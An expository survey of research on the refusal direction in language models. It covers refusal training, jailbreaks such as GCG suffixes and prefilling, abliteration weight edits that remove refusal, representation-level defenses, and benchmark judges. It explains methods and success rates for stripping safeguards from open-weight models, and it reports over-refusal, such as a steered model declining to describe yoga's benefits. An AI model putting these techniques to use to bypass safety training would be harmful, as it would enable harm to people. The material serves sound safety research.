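# The refusal direction in language models and the defenses that act on internal representations

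## How chat models learn to refuse and where a defense can act

The refusal direction is a direction in a chat model's internal activity that controls whether the model refuses a request. Harmful and harmless prompts differ along it on average. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one in each of 13 open chat models, and when they erased it, the models mostly stopped refusing. A year earlier, other researchers had broken refusal through the prompt alone, using greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method that searches for a string, usually meaningless to people, that makes a model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. Several defenses now act on the model's internal activity instead of its text. Researchers disagree about how well these defenses work, partly because they disagree about what refusal training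 does to a model and how to count broken refusals.

### Refusal training

A language model begins as a base model, trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This training alone does not teach it to refuse harmful requests reliably. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on 330 harmful instructions. The base version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, while the chat version gave none.

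Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, makes the difference. In supervised fine-tuning developers collect prompts together with the responses they want, and adjust the model's weights θ to lower

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

averaged over the data. Here x is the prompt, y_t is the t-th token of the wanted response, and π_θ is the probability the model gives that token after everything before it. To teach refusal, developers mix harmful requests with refusals as their wanted responses into the ordinary examples. It takes surprisingly few. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions, and a few hundred, about 3% of the data, already made the model substantially safer.

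Most developers then train on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chat model trains to score well with that second model. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used this method to build an assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For the harmlessness data, according to *Constitutional AI* (2022), crowdworkers write prompts that are likely to draw out something harmful and mark the more harmless of two replies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on such pairs without the separate scoring model.

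Too many refusals in the training data cause over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Bianchi and colleagues' models began to reject questions like "How can I kill weeds?" *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) suggests that this happens because refusals in safety data tend to open with the same boilerplate, which training ties to the surface wording of harmful prompts. Harmless prompts can share that wording.

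Stock refusal openings also matter for attacks. Qi and colleagues found that 96.1% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to their harmful instructions began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made the base model, which has had no refusal training, continue from "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. So a model can look safe even if training changes little more than its first few words. They also found that the chat model's token predictions along a harmful answer differed greatly from the base model's at the start, but much less later on. They attribute this to how chat models are trained. People who write example refusals do not start with half a harmful answer and then stop, and a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful continuations that RLHF would penalize.

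This shallowness probably comes from the usual fine-tuning recipe rather than from fine-tuning itself. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged form of preference training that suppresses unsafe tokens about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO does between the 20th and 100th tokens of a response.

### Jailbreaks and what the attacker holds

A jailbreak is any input or manipulation that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. For prompts there is a compact definition from Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*: given a harmful goal G, find a prompt P such that

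$$\text{JUDGE}(\text{LLM}(P),\, G) = \text{True}$$

The attacker may use any sequence of tokens. Some attackers write jailbreaks by hand, some use another language model to rewrite the request until it works, and GCG uses the target model's gradients.

An attacker who reaches a model only through a chat window can do little more than write prompts. A programming interface may allow more. Some let customers fine-tune the model, and Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that the interface for Claude, Anthropic's closed model, let users prefill an answer, which means writing its opening for the model to continue. In both cases the provider can still filter or log traffic and ban users. These controls don't apply to someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can inspect and edit. That person can always prefill an answer with an opening that agrees to the request. As Qi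 and colleagues prefilled more tokens of a harmful reply, the harmful share of answers rose from near zero to over 50%. An attacker with the weights can also retrain the model. Six gradient steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, from 1.5% to 87.9%.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that an attacker who has the weights doesn't need clever prompts, and that full robustness against such an attacker is only an aspiration. They preferred to test "gray-box" attackers, who lack access to key parts of the defense. But suffixes computed on an open model sometimes work on a closed one, so the two cases are not fully separate.

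### Activations, the residual stream and directions

Nearly all current chat models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-2-7B. This list is the token's activation, and it passes through a stack of layers. Writing x_i^(l) for the activation of token i at the start of layer l, Arditi and colleagues give one layer's work as

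$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

For each token, attention (Attn) brings in information from that token and the ones before it. The MLP, a small neural network, then processes each token separately. Both add their output to the token's activation, and this running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token.

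Chat models also wrap each request in a template, with markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. Arditi and colleagues looked for refusal at the template tokens that follow the request, when the model has processed the whole request but has not begun its response.

An activation is a list of numbers, or vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. If one of them, r̂, has length 1, then x · r̂ is how far x extends along r̂. In two dimensions, with r̂ = (0.8, 0.6), the activation (3, 4) gives 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8, while (−3, 4), which has the same length, gives −2.4 + 2.4 = 0. Dividing x · r̂ by the length of x gives the cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between the two vectors. It is 0.96 for the first activation and 0 for the second.

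Many researchers hypothesize that language models represent concepts as directions, so that the dot product of an activation with the right vector measures how strongly a concept is present. Arditi and colleagues cite work on directions for truth, humor, sentiment and the language of a text. The weaker evidence for this hypothesis shows only that a concept can be read from the activations. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a linear classifier separates harmful from harmless content well at the tokens that open the assistant's turn, and much less well at the tokens the model has just generated. But a concept can be readable without affecting what the model does next. To show that it has an effect, researchers have to change the activation along the direction and see the behavior change. Even then, the name they give the direction is a guess. Arditi and colleagues say that theirs might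 stand for "harm" or "danger", or for nothing that has a simple name.

### Defenses on text and defenses on representations

Refusal training is a text-level defense, since its loss function scores the words the model produces. So are filters that check the prompt on its way in or the answer on its way out. The perplexity filter is a good example because it is so simple. GCG suffixes are gibberish, and a language model finds gibberish improbable. Jain and colleagues computed

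$$-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

for a prompt X and blocked the prompt if the value exceeded a threshold. A version that checks the prompt in short windows stopped every GCG prompt on all five models they tried. It also blocked nearly one in ten ordinary prompts. And it protects against gibberish only. On the open chat model Vicuna, Chao and colleagues measured GCG at 80% success without the filter and 3% with it. PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request in fluent prose, stood at 69% either way.

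Those figures came from attacks built for the undefended model. An adaptive attack, designed or optimized against the specific defense being tested, can only do better, so Chao and colleagues treat such results as a lower bound on attack success. Jain and colleagues tried an adaptive attack, searching for suffixes that were both effective and fluent. They struggled to find any and attributed this to the weakness of current text optimizers, which may improve.

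A representation-level defense trains, alters or reads a model's activations. Latent adversarial training perturbs them while the model learns to behave well; refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) removes the refusal direction during training; circuit breakers push the activations behind harmful output away from their original direction; and activation monitors read the activations and raise an alarm without changing the model. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) make the clearest case for working at this level in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They argue that training on outputs teaches a model to enter a refusing state but leaves the states that lead to harmful text available to any attack that gets past the refusal. A defender can't cover the endless prompts that might elicit a harmful answer, but can cover the internal states that produce it if those states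 are few and alike.

Most of the argument depends on that "if", and only experiments can settle it. The division is also a loose one, because all training changes activations and the approaches differ only in where the developer measures or intervenes. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) sorts defenses differently, into changes to the model and safeguards around it. This second distinction matters for open-weight releases, because anyone who downloads the model can leave out a filter or a monitor.

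### Adversarial training as a game

Several of these defenses descend from adversarial training, which researchers first developed for image classifiers. One can write it as a game between two players:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\Big]$$

The inner step looks for the perturbation δ, within an allowed set Δ, that makes the model f_θ do worst on input x with desired output y. The outer step adjusts the weights to do better against that perturbation, and the search repeats on the updated model. With images, δ is a slight change to the pixels, and one to five gradient computations are enough to find a damaging one.

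Attacks on text are harder to compute than attacks on images, because tokens are discrete and can't be changed by small amounts. Jain and colleagues estimated that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than image attacks. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes to produce a single GCG prompt on a model with 7 billion parameters, so their adversarial training method, R2D2, keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and improves a few of them at each step instead of starting afresh. GCG succeeded against the resulting model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The gain was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR.

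The loss of ability is harder to determine. Mazeika and colleagues scored their model at 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and a comparable model without the defense at 6.5. Zou and colleagues later scored that same comparison model at 7.6, which would make the loss about three times as large. Activations are continuous, as pixels are, so an inner player that perturbs them can use gradients directly and with little compute. The changes in the set Δ then need not be ones that any prompt can produce, and whether training against them helps with real prompts has to be tested by experiment.

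### What the tests measure

The same few tests recur throughout this literature.

| Test | Contents | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Harmful instructions, released with GCG | Compliance with harmful requests |
| HarmBench | 510 harmful behaviors: 200 standard, 100 on copyright, 100 with a context passage, 110 with an image | Compliance with harmful requests |
| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful behaviors and 100 harmless ones on the same topics | Compliance, with a check on over-refusal |
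| XSTest | Safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" | Over-refusal |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects | Knowledge |
| MT-Bench | Open-ended questions over more than one turn | Conversational ability |

The three harmful sets overlap. JailbreakBench takes 18% of its behaviors from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition. Not every item is dangerous. One of HarmBench's authors spent ten minutes on Google with each of 20 AdvBench requests and could satisfy half of them. The over-refusal checks matter because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score on the harmful sets. Llama-2 refused more than 60% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests with no added defense.

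### Why the same attack can get different scores

Measuring an attack's success rate requires a judge, a person or program that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and responses. A rule that looks for stock refusal phrases agreed with the experts 56.0% of the time, HarmBench's classifier 78.3%, and the open model Llama-3-70B 90.7%. Standards also differ, as HarmBench counts a clear attempt as a success, even malicious code that does not run, whereas *JailMeter* (2026) requires a complete answer.

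A judge's errors do not simply cancel out in a comparison. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected score as

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures it wrongly counts. In their example two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Yet one comes out at 60% and the other at 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on them. A defense that changes how a model's answers read could shift its score in just this way.

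*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that common judges did little better than chance against 6,642 human labels on answers from models under attack. However, the labelers saw only answers that one judge had flagged as harmful, so the sample left out the easy refusals and can't show how much harm that judge missed. The result still suggests that many reported attack successes are false alarms. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction.

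The measured success rate also depends on the number of tries. If a request has a 1% chance of success each time, then 392 tries give at least one success with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 times per prompt at a very random setting, with no jailbreak, and recorded at least one success on 83% of 160 supposedly harmful prompts. Many of those prompts were rather mild, but a single-try rate and a best-of-50 rate are still not directly comparable.

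The system prompt, the instructions a provider places before the conversation, also affects whether a model refuses. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama-2-7B-Chat's weights and measured an attack success rate on HarmBench of 22.6% with the default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, and 79.9% without it. For Qwen 7B, whose default prompt is minimal, the rates were 79.2% with the prompt and 74.8% without it. The wording of the prompts does not seem to explain the whole difference between the models, and the two families may respond differently to system-level instructions. The higher Llama figure is the relevant one for an attacker who has the weights, since they can remove the system prompt.

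## Intervention experiments that remove or add one direction

Arditi and colleagues tested whether their direction controls refusal by removing it while chat models processed harmful requests and adding it while the models processed harmless ones. If it does, the models should comply with the harmful requests and refuse the harmless ones. They ran both tests on 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The developers of Qwen and Yi had taught refusal by fine-tuning on examples, while Google and Meta had used preference training for Gemma and Llama, so the result doesn't depend on one training method.

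### Finding the direction

The method needs little data. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful instructions from AdvBench and two similar collections, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They used another 32 of each kind to choose among candidate directions, and kept all of these prompts out of the final tests.

They then recorded the activation x_i^(l) at each layer l and each template token i that follows the request, and averaged it over each set:

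$$\mu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad \nu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

The difference-in-means vector r points from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, and its length is the distance between them. Averaging cancels out variation within each set, such as the topic of a request, but keeps every systematic difference between the sets, which could include differences in style unrelated to harm.

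Each pair of a layer and a token gives one candidate. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five template tokens after the request, which makes 160 candidates. Generating full answers to compare them all would be slow, so the researchers used a shortcut. Each model tends to open its refusals with the same token or two, such as "I" in "I cannot". They added up the probabilities of these tokens to get P, the approximate probability that the answer will be a refusal, and took the log-odds:

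$$\log \frac{P}{1-P}$$

Each candidate direction was scored by the average log-odds of refusal on harmful prompts with the direction removed, and on harmless prompts with it added. Log-odds of zero mean that refusal is as likely as not. A third score measured how much removing the direction changed the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts, using the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between probability distributions. The selected direction was the one whose removal lowered refusal the most, among candidates that pushed the log-odds on harmless prompts above zero when added and kept the KL divergence under 0.1 when removed.

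They also excluded the last fifth of the layers. A direction from those layers might only represent the word "I", and removing it would block the wording of a refusal without affecting what leads the model to refuse. A later check suggests they avoided this problem, since Llama-3 8B could still repeat a stock refusal sentence when asked, even with the direction removed.

### Removing and adding it

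Let r̂ be the chosen vector scaled to length 1. Directional ablation replaces each activation x with

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^{\top} x)$$

The term in brackets is the component of x along r̂. For example, if r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and x = (5, 5, 2), this component is 3 + 4 = 7. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (4.2, 5.6, 0) from x leaves (0.8, −0.6, 2), whose component along r̂ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The third entry does not change because the third entry of r̂ is 0. Arditi and colleagues applied this subtraction at every token and every layer, after both attention and the MLP, so that no part of the model could write the direction back into the residual stream.

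Activation addition uses the vector at its full length, at every token but only in the layer it came from:

$$x' = x + r$$

Suppose r = (3, 4, 0), which has length 5 and the same direction as r̂ above. The activation (1, −1, 2) has a component of −0.2 along r̂. Adding r gives (4, 3, 2), which has a component of 4.8.

Ablation sets the component along the direction to zero wherever it started, while addition moves every activation by the same amount. Subtracting r broke refusal about as well as ablation, but it had larger side effects because it pushed harmless prompts, which were already low along the direction, to values outside the model's normal range. On Llama-3 8B's own ordinary answers, the average loss per token was 0.195 with no intervention, 0.213 under ablation and 0.441 under subtraction. Ablation can also move harmless prompts away from their usual value, which need not be zero.

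### What happened to refusal

The models normally refused nearly all of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests, but ablating the refusal direction mostly stopped them from refusing. Arditi and colleagues checked each answer for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and separately used Llama Guard 2, an open model that Meta trained to recognize unsafe content, to classify it as safe or unsafe. With ablation, the share of Llama-3 8B's answers containing a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share classified as safe fell from 97% to 15%.

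The gap between 1% and 15% consists of answers that are neither refusals nor harmful. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, one edited model agreed to help and then explained that the Earth is round. Another wrote a bomb tutorial that listed roughly the ingredients of a bath bomb. The two scores can also differ in the opposite way, as when Qwen 72B opened with a refusal phrase and then answered the request.

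Adding r had the opposite effect, making the models refuse harmless instructions they normally follow. The researchers tested this on 100 instructions from Alpaca. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous, and it called a request for a list of verbs "illegal and unethical".

### The same effect through the weights

Ablation as described requires someone to intervene while the model runs, but a single edit to the weights can have the same effect. Each layer only adds its output to the residual stream, and removing a component from a sum is the same as removing it from every term. Editing the weights that produce those terms therefore permanently stops the model from writing along the direction. Arditi and colleagues prove that the two methods are mathematically equivalent, so the results for one hold for the other. Practitioners now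 call this kind of permanent edit abliteration. It needs a set of harmful requests but no harmful answers or gradient training, and the researchers put the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at less than $5. They did not think it changed the risks of releasing model weights by much, because fine-tuning could already remove refusal.

They tested the edited models on 159 HarmBench behaviors, scored with HarmBench's own classifier. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

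| Model | No attack | GCG, one search per prompt | Weight edit, default system prompt | Weight edit, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 34.5 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 28.0 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 36.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.5 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 83.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | not reported | 78.0 | 79.2 |

On the two smaller Qwen models, a single edit worked as well as a separate GCG search for every prompt. The researchers also ran the edited Qwen models with Llama-2's default prompt to test whether the safety guidelines in it explain Llama-2's lower success rates. Qwen's rates barely changed (75.5% for the 7B model and 78.0% for the 14B). They then tried 12 system prompts on the 7B versions of Llama-2 and Qwen. Success averaged 30.0% on Llama-2, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7% on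 Qwen, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points.

The edit had little effect on most other benchmarks. Across the 13 models, scores on MMLU changed by between −2.0 and +0.2 points, and scores on ARC, a set of school science questions, by between −1.1 and +0.7. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, most changes were under two points, but Qwen 7B lost 6.3. All 13 models did worse on TruthfulQA, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. This test asks questions that people often answer with a popular falsehood. Many of them concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, topics on which safety-trained models have learned to push back. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, Llama-3 8B normally rejects the premise, but the edited version suggested reasons for the cover-up. The lower scores therefore seem to reflect the same change in behavior rather than a loss of knowledge,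 although the benchmark can't separate the two.

### What "necessary and sufficient" means here

Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal. They call it necessary because removing it stops the model from refusing, and sufficient because adding it makes the model refuse requests it would otherwise answer.

Both claims have limits, some of which appear in the paper's own data. The system-prompt results qualify the claim that the direction is necessary for refusal. With the direction removed, Llama-2 70B still gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of requests when it had its default system prompt. Some of the other answers may have been evasive rather than refusals, but something other than the direction was keeping them safe.

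The evidence that adding the direction is enough to cause refusal varies across models. For Llama-3 8B, adding the chosen vector to harmless validation prompts raised the average log-odds of refusal to 7.7, which is near certainty. For Llama-3 70B, the average was 0.13, or roughly even odds, and that vector only just passed the selection rule.

The researchers chose the direction from many candidates because it removed refusal when ablated and caused refusal when added, then showed that it had the same effects on new prompts. This is a fair test of whether the direction generalizes, but not of whether it is unique, which later geometric studies dispute. The researchers describe their selection procedure as heuristic and probably not optimal, and present the work as an existence proof. Both interventions also force activations to values that may never occur in normal use, so they show more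 clearly what the direction can do than what it usually does.

Scoring is another weak point, because phrase matching can undercount or overcount refusals. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026), phrase matching was checked on 50 hand-labeled answers from a reasoning model. It recognized every case of compliance but only 36% of refusals, while a Llama Guard model recognized 84% of the refusals. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), phrase matching on full answers from edited chat models gave a refusal rate 8.4 percentage points higher than WildGuard, a refusal classifier, did. This was mostly because the edited models complied at length and added safety disclaimers near the end. Nobody labeled those answers by hand, so it isn't certain which measure was right.

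This is a bigger problem for the addition result than for the ablation result, which two harm classifiers support. A response to a question about yoga is safe whether or not the model refuses, so a harm classifier can't detect the refusal. The evidence for the addition result therefore comes from matching refusal phrases and reading the examples.

### What the direction stands for

The interventions don't show whether the direction represents refusal itself or harm that later layers turn into refusal, because the model would refuse in either case. In the original paper, Arditi and colleagues took the directions from four chat models and found that, in the corresponding base models, harmful prompts scored high along them and harmless prompts scored low. This favors the second interpretation, and refusal training seems to have used a distinction already present in the base models.

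More recent work suggests, by contrast, that the direction does not simply represent dangerous content. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) extracted the direction again in two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and confirmed that adding and removing it had the expected effects. The paper then compared open and multiple-choice versions of the same questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama-3.1-8B refused some of the open questions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones. Similarity to the refusal direction also changed with the format, although the dangerous content was the same. For the open questions the model mostly refused, the cosine similarity between its activation and the direction was about 0.11 to 0.12. For the same questions in multiple-choice form, it was about 0.035, close to the 0.03 of benign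 prompts, while plainly harmful prompts reached 0.34. The result was much weaker on Qwen3-8B, which refused few questions.

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reports a similar gap across languages. Llama-3.1-8B refused in 75% of cases in a group of languages that includes Arabic and Korean, but in only 31% in a group with less training data that includes Turkish and Hindi. In the second group, a simple classifier could still use the model's activations to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, scoring at least 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The activations did not extend far enough along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. The evidence is correlational, and the refusal direction came from English prompts, so it may fit other languages less well.

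The disagreement may be partly about definitions. Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful with harmless prompts, whereas Epifantsev and colleagues and Ifebi and colleagues contrasted prompts the model refused with prompts it answered. The second contrast defines the direction by refusal itself. In ordinary English chat the two contrasts largely coincide, because models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. They differ in the unusual cases where a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, which are the cases that matter for attacks.

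### Newer chat models

The original study used models from 2024 or earlier. Young ran the broadest test on newer models, applying weight edits to older and newer releases from the same families and using WildGuard to judge the answers to 972 harmful prompts. An automated search tuned each edit over 100 trials, and Young accepted only edits that barely changed the model's first-token probabilities on harmless prompts. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that each model still refused. The last column covers a refined edit that also removes one direction but changes the rest of the weights less.

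| Model | Released | Unedited | Difference-in-means edit | Refined one-direction edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 76.8 | 47.4 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 89.9 | 74.3 | 14.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | June 2024 | 88.3 | 73.8 | 45.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | April 2026 | 89.3 | 90.1 | 40.4 |
| OLMo-2-32B | March 2025 | 83.2 | 33.5 | 3.6 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | December 2025 | 84.1 | 68.3 | 65.0 |
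| Mistral-Small-2409 | September 2024 | 55.7 | 32.8 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | June 2025 | 73.6 | 28.5 | 4.0 |

The plain edit replicated poorly. It left a lot of refusal in most models, old and new, and had no effect on Gemma-4-31B. But the last column shows that removing one direction was enough to eliminate most refusal in both Qwen models, both Mistral models and the older OLMo. In those models, the plain edit probably failed because of how it was carried out, not because refusal needs more than one direction. The results for Gemma and Olmo-3.1 are harder to explain.

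The architecture of the Gemma and OLMo models partly explains their resistance to weight edits. The proof that a weight edit equals ablation assumes that the edited weights write straight into the residual stream. In these models, a normalization step comes in between and multiplies each entry of the output by its own learned factor, which can restore some of the removed direction. For example, the vector (0.8, −0.6, 2) from the earlier example has no component along (0.6, 0.8, 0). If the factors are 2, 1 and 1, it becomes (1.6, −0.6, 2), which has a component of 0.48 along that direction. When Young corrected the refined edit for this, refusal fell by a further 19.9 points on Gemma-4-31B, but the model also lost an average of 21.4 points on tests of ability. On Olmo-3.1-32B the correction lowered refusal by only 7.5 points, so most of that model's resistance has some other cause. Ablation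 during a run would avoid this problem because it acts on the residual stream itself, but Young tested only weight edits.

The figures are also noisy, and they depend on the limits Young set. When he repeated the search on two smaller Qwen models with a different random seed, refusal changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. Edited versions that other people had published refused far less than his best ones, 1.4% on Qwen3.8-27B and 0.7% on Olmo-3.1-32B, with almost no loss of ability, though those edits may have gone beyond removing one direction. Even so, the table doesn't measure how well these models resist a determined attacker.

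### Reasoning models

A chat model like those from 2024 has to choose whether to refuse or comply by the time it writes its first word. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, often a long one, and can decide at any point in it. Reasoning models are therefore a harder test for methods that measure refusal at a few template tokens.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, repeated the ablation experiment on four reasoning models. They derived one direction from the template tokens after the prompt and another from the chain-of-thought tokens. Ablating either direction reduced refusal but did not eliminate it. On 487 held-out prompts, some of them borderline, refusal by Qwen3-8B fell from 60.0% to 8.5% with the template direction and 7.5% with the chain-of-thought direction. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, it fell from 93.4%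 to 7.0% and 3.5%, respectively.

Ablation was less effective on the 24 prompts that all four models had always refused. For these prompts, the researchers report StrongREJECT scores, which run from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing harmful answer. GPT-OSS-20B averaged 0.56 with the template direction and 0.52 with the other. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the outputs of its larger reasoning model, averaged 0.29 and 0.89, so the choice of tokens made a large difference for this model. Ablation also reduced general ability more than in the original study. Scores on difficult math, science and reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value. These tests are harder than MMLU or GSM8K and need longer answers, which may explain some of the difference, but Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal is less cleanly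 separable from general ability in reasoning models.

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), another replication, got a cleaner result on Qwen3-14B. Ablating the direction gave a 91% success rate on JailbreakBench's harmful instructions. Adding it gave a 1% success rate on harmless Alpaca instructions, so the model refused almost all of them.

One reason for the mixed results is that the final answer depends on the chain of thought as well as the activations. Yang and colleagues separated the two influences in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using 100 harmful requests that the model always refused. They steered the model by subtracting a multiple of the refusal direction. When they kept the original chain of thought, which had already reached a refusal, the steered model complied in at most 39% of cases (43% with a direction taken from the end of the chain of thought). Compliance was 70% with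 no chain of thought and 94% when the model could write a new one under steering. The unsteered model complied 48% of the time when given these new chains of thought.

The 94% is the figure to compare with the original experiment, because in both cases the model wrote everything under the intervention. By that comparison, the direction still has most of its effect. But the model's own text can now preserve a decision after the intervention stops, or counteract an intervention that comes too late. Yamaguchi and colleagues saw the same influence without changing any activations. In the distilled models, one first sentence could lead to consistent refusal and another with nearly the same meaning to consistent compliance. The steering results come from a single model, and the percentages are for the best layer, so they may somewhat overstate the effect.

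Studies disagree on whether a single direction can remove refusal from GPT-OSS-20B. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that none does. A direction from the end of the prompt turned only 4% of held-out refusals into coherent compliance, and one from the last token of the chain of thought turned none. A direction averaged over the whole chain of thought removed refusal in 88% of cases, but it made the output incoherent. Yamaguchi and colleagues had also found that the model broke down when they removed the template direction. About 40% of its chains of thought never finished, and some ended in loops or gibberish. But they report that the other 60% led to highly harmful answers, and that only about 4% failed to finish when they removed the chain-of-thought direction. A stricter definition of coherence can't easily explain such a large gap between the two studies.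 The two groups built their directions from different prompts, and OpenAI trained this model to reason explicitly about safety policies, which may make the result more sensitive to such choices.

The largest model in any of these experiments has 72 billion parameters, so there is no evidence of this kind for larger models. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on closed models because they have no access to the activations.

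## Measurements of what optimized suffixes do inside a model

Someone who can only write prompts can't ablate the refusal direction, but some prompts break refusal as thoroughly as ablation does. Researchers have compared a model's activations with and without such prompts to see whether the prompts also act on that direction. They have mostly studied GCG suffixes, because the request stays the same and only the suffix varies.

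### How GCG finds a suffix

Before 2023, people wrote most jailbreaks by hand, and automatic searches rarely worked on chat models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) made automatic search reliable by combining three ideas that already existed in similar forms.

The first is the target. A search for a string that makes one particular harmful answer likely would need that answer in advance, and the string would fit only one request. GCG aims instead for an opening that agrees to the request and repeats it, such as "Sure, here is how to" followed by the task. If x is the request, s the suffix and y* this opening, the search tries to lower

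$$L(s) = -\log p(y^* \mid x, s)$$

A model that has begun its answer this way will probably continue, which is also why prefilling works. The opening repeats the request because a suffix optimized only to produce the word "Sure" could succeed by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke.

The second idea is to guide the search with the gradient of the loss. Tokens can't be changed by small amounts, but the gradient estimates how much each possible swap of one token would help. The estimate is rough because it treats a swap as a small change, so GCG uses it only to make a shortlist. It then computes the true loss for a random sample of the shortlisted swaps, keeps the best one and repeats. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, chose one position in the string beforehand and compared swaps only there, while GCG compares swaps at every position. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a single AutoPrompt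 suffix worked on 35% of unseen requests and a single GCG suffix worked on 84%.

The third is to add up the loss over many requests and more than one model while searching for a single string. The resulting string is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one request or model.

### Success rates in 2023 and on newer models

Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt at the harmful task. A suffix optimized on 25 requests worked on 98% of 100 new requests for Vicuna-7B and 84% for Llama-2. Optimizing a separate suffix for each request reached 99% for Vicuna-7B and 56% for Llama-2, so the shared suffix did better on Llama-2. HarmBench later reported 34.5% for individual searches on the same Llama model, using different requests and a different judge.

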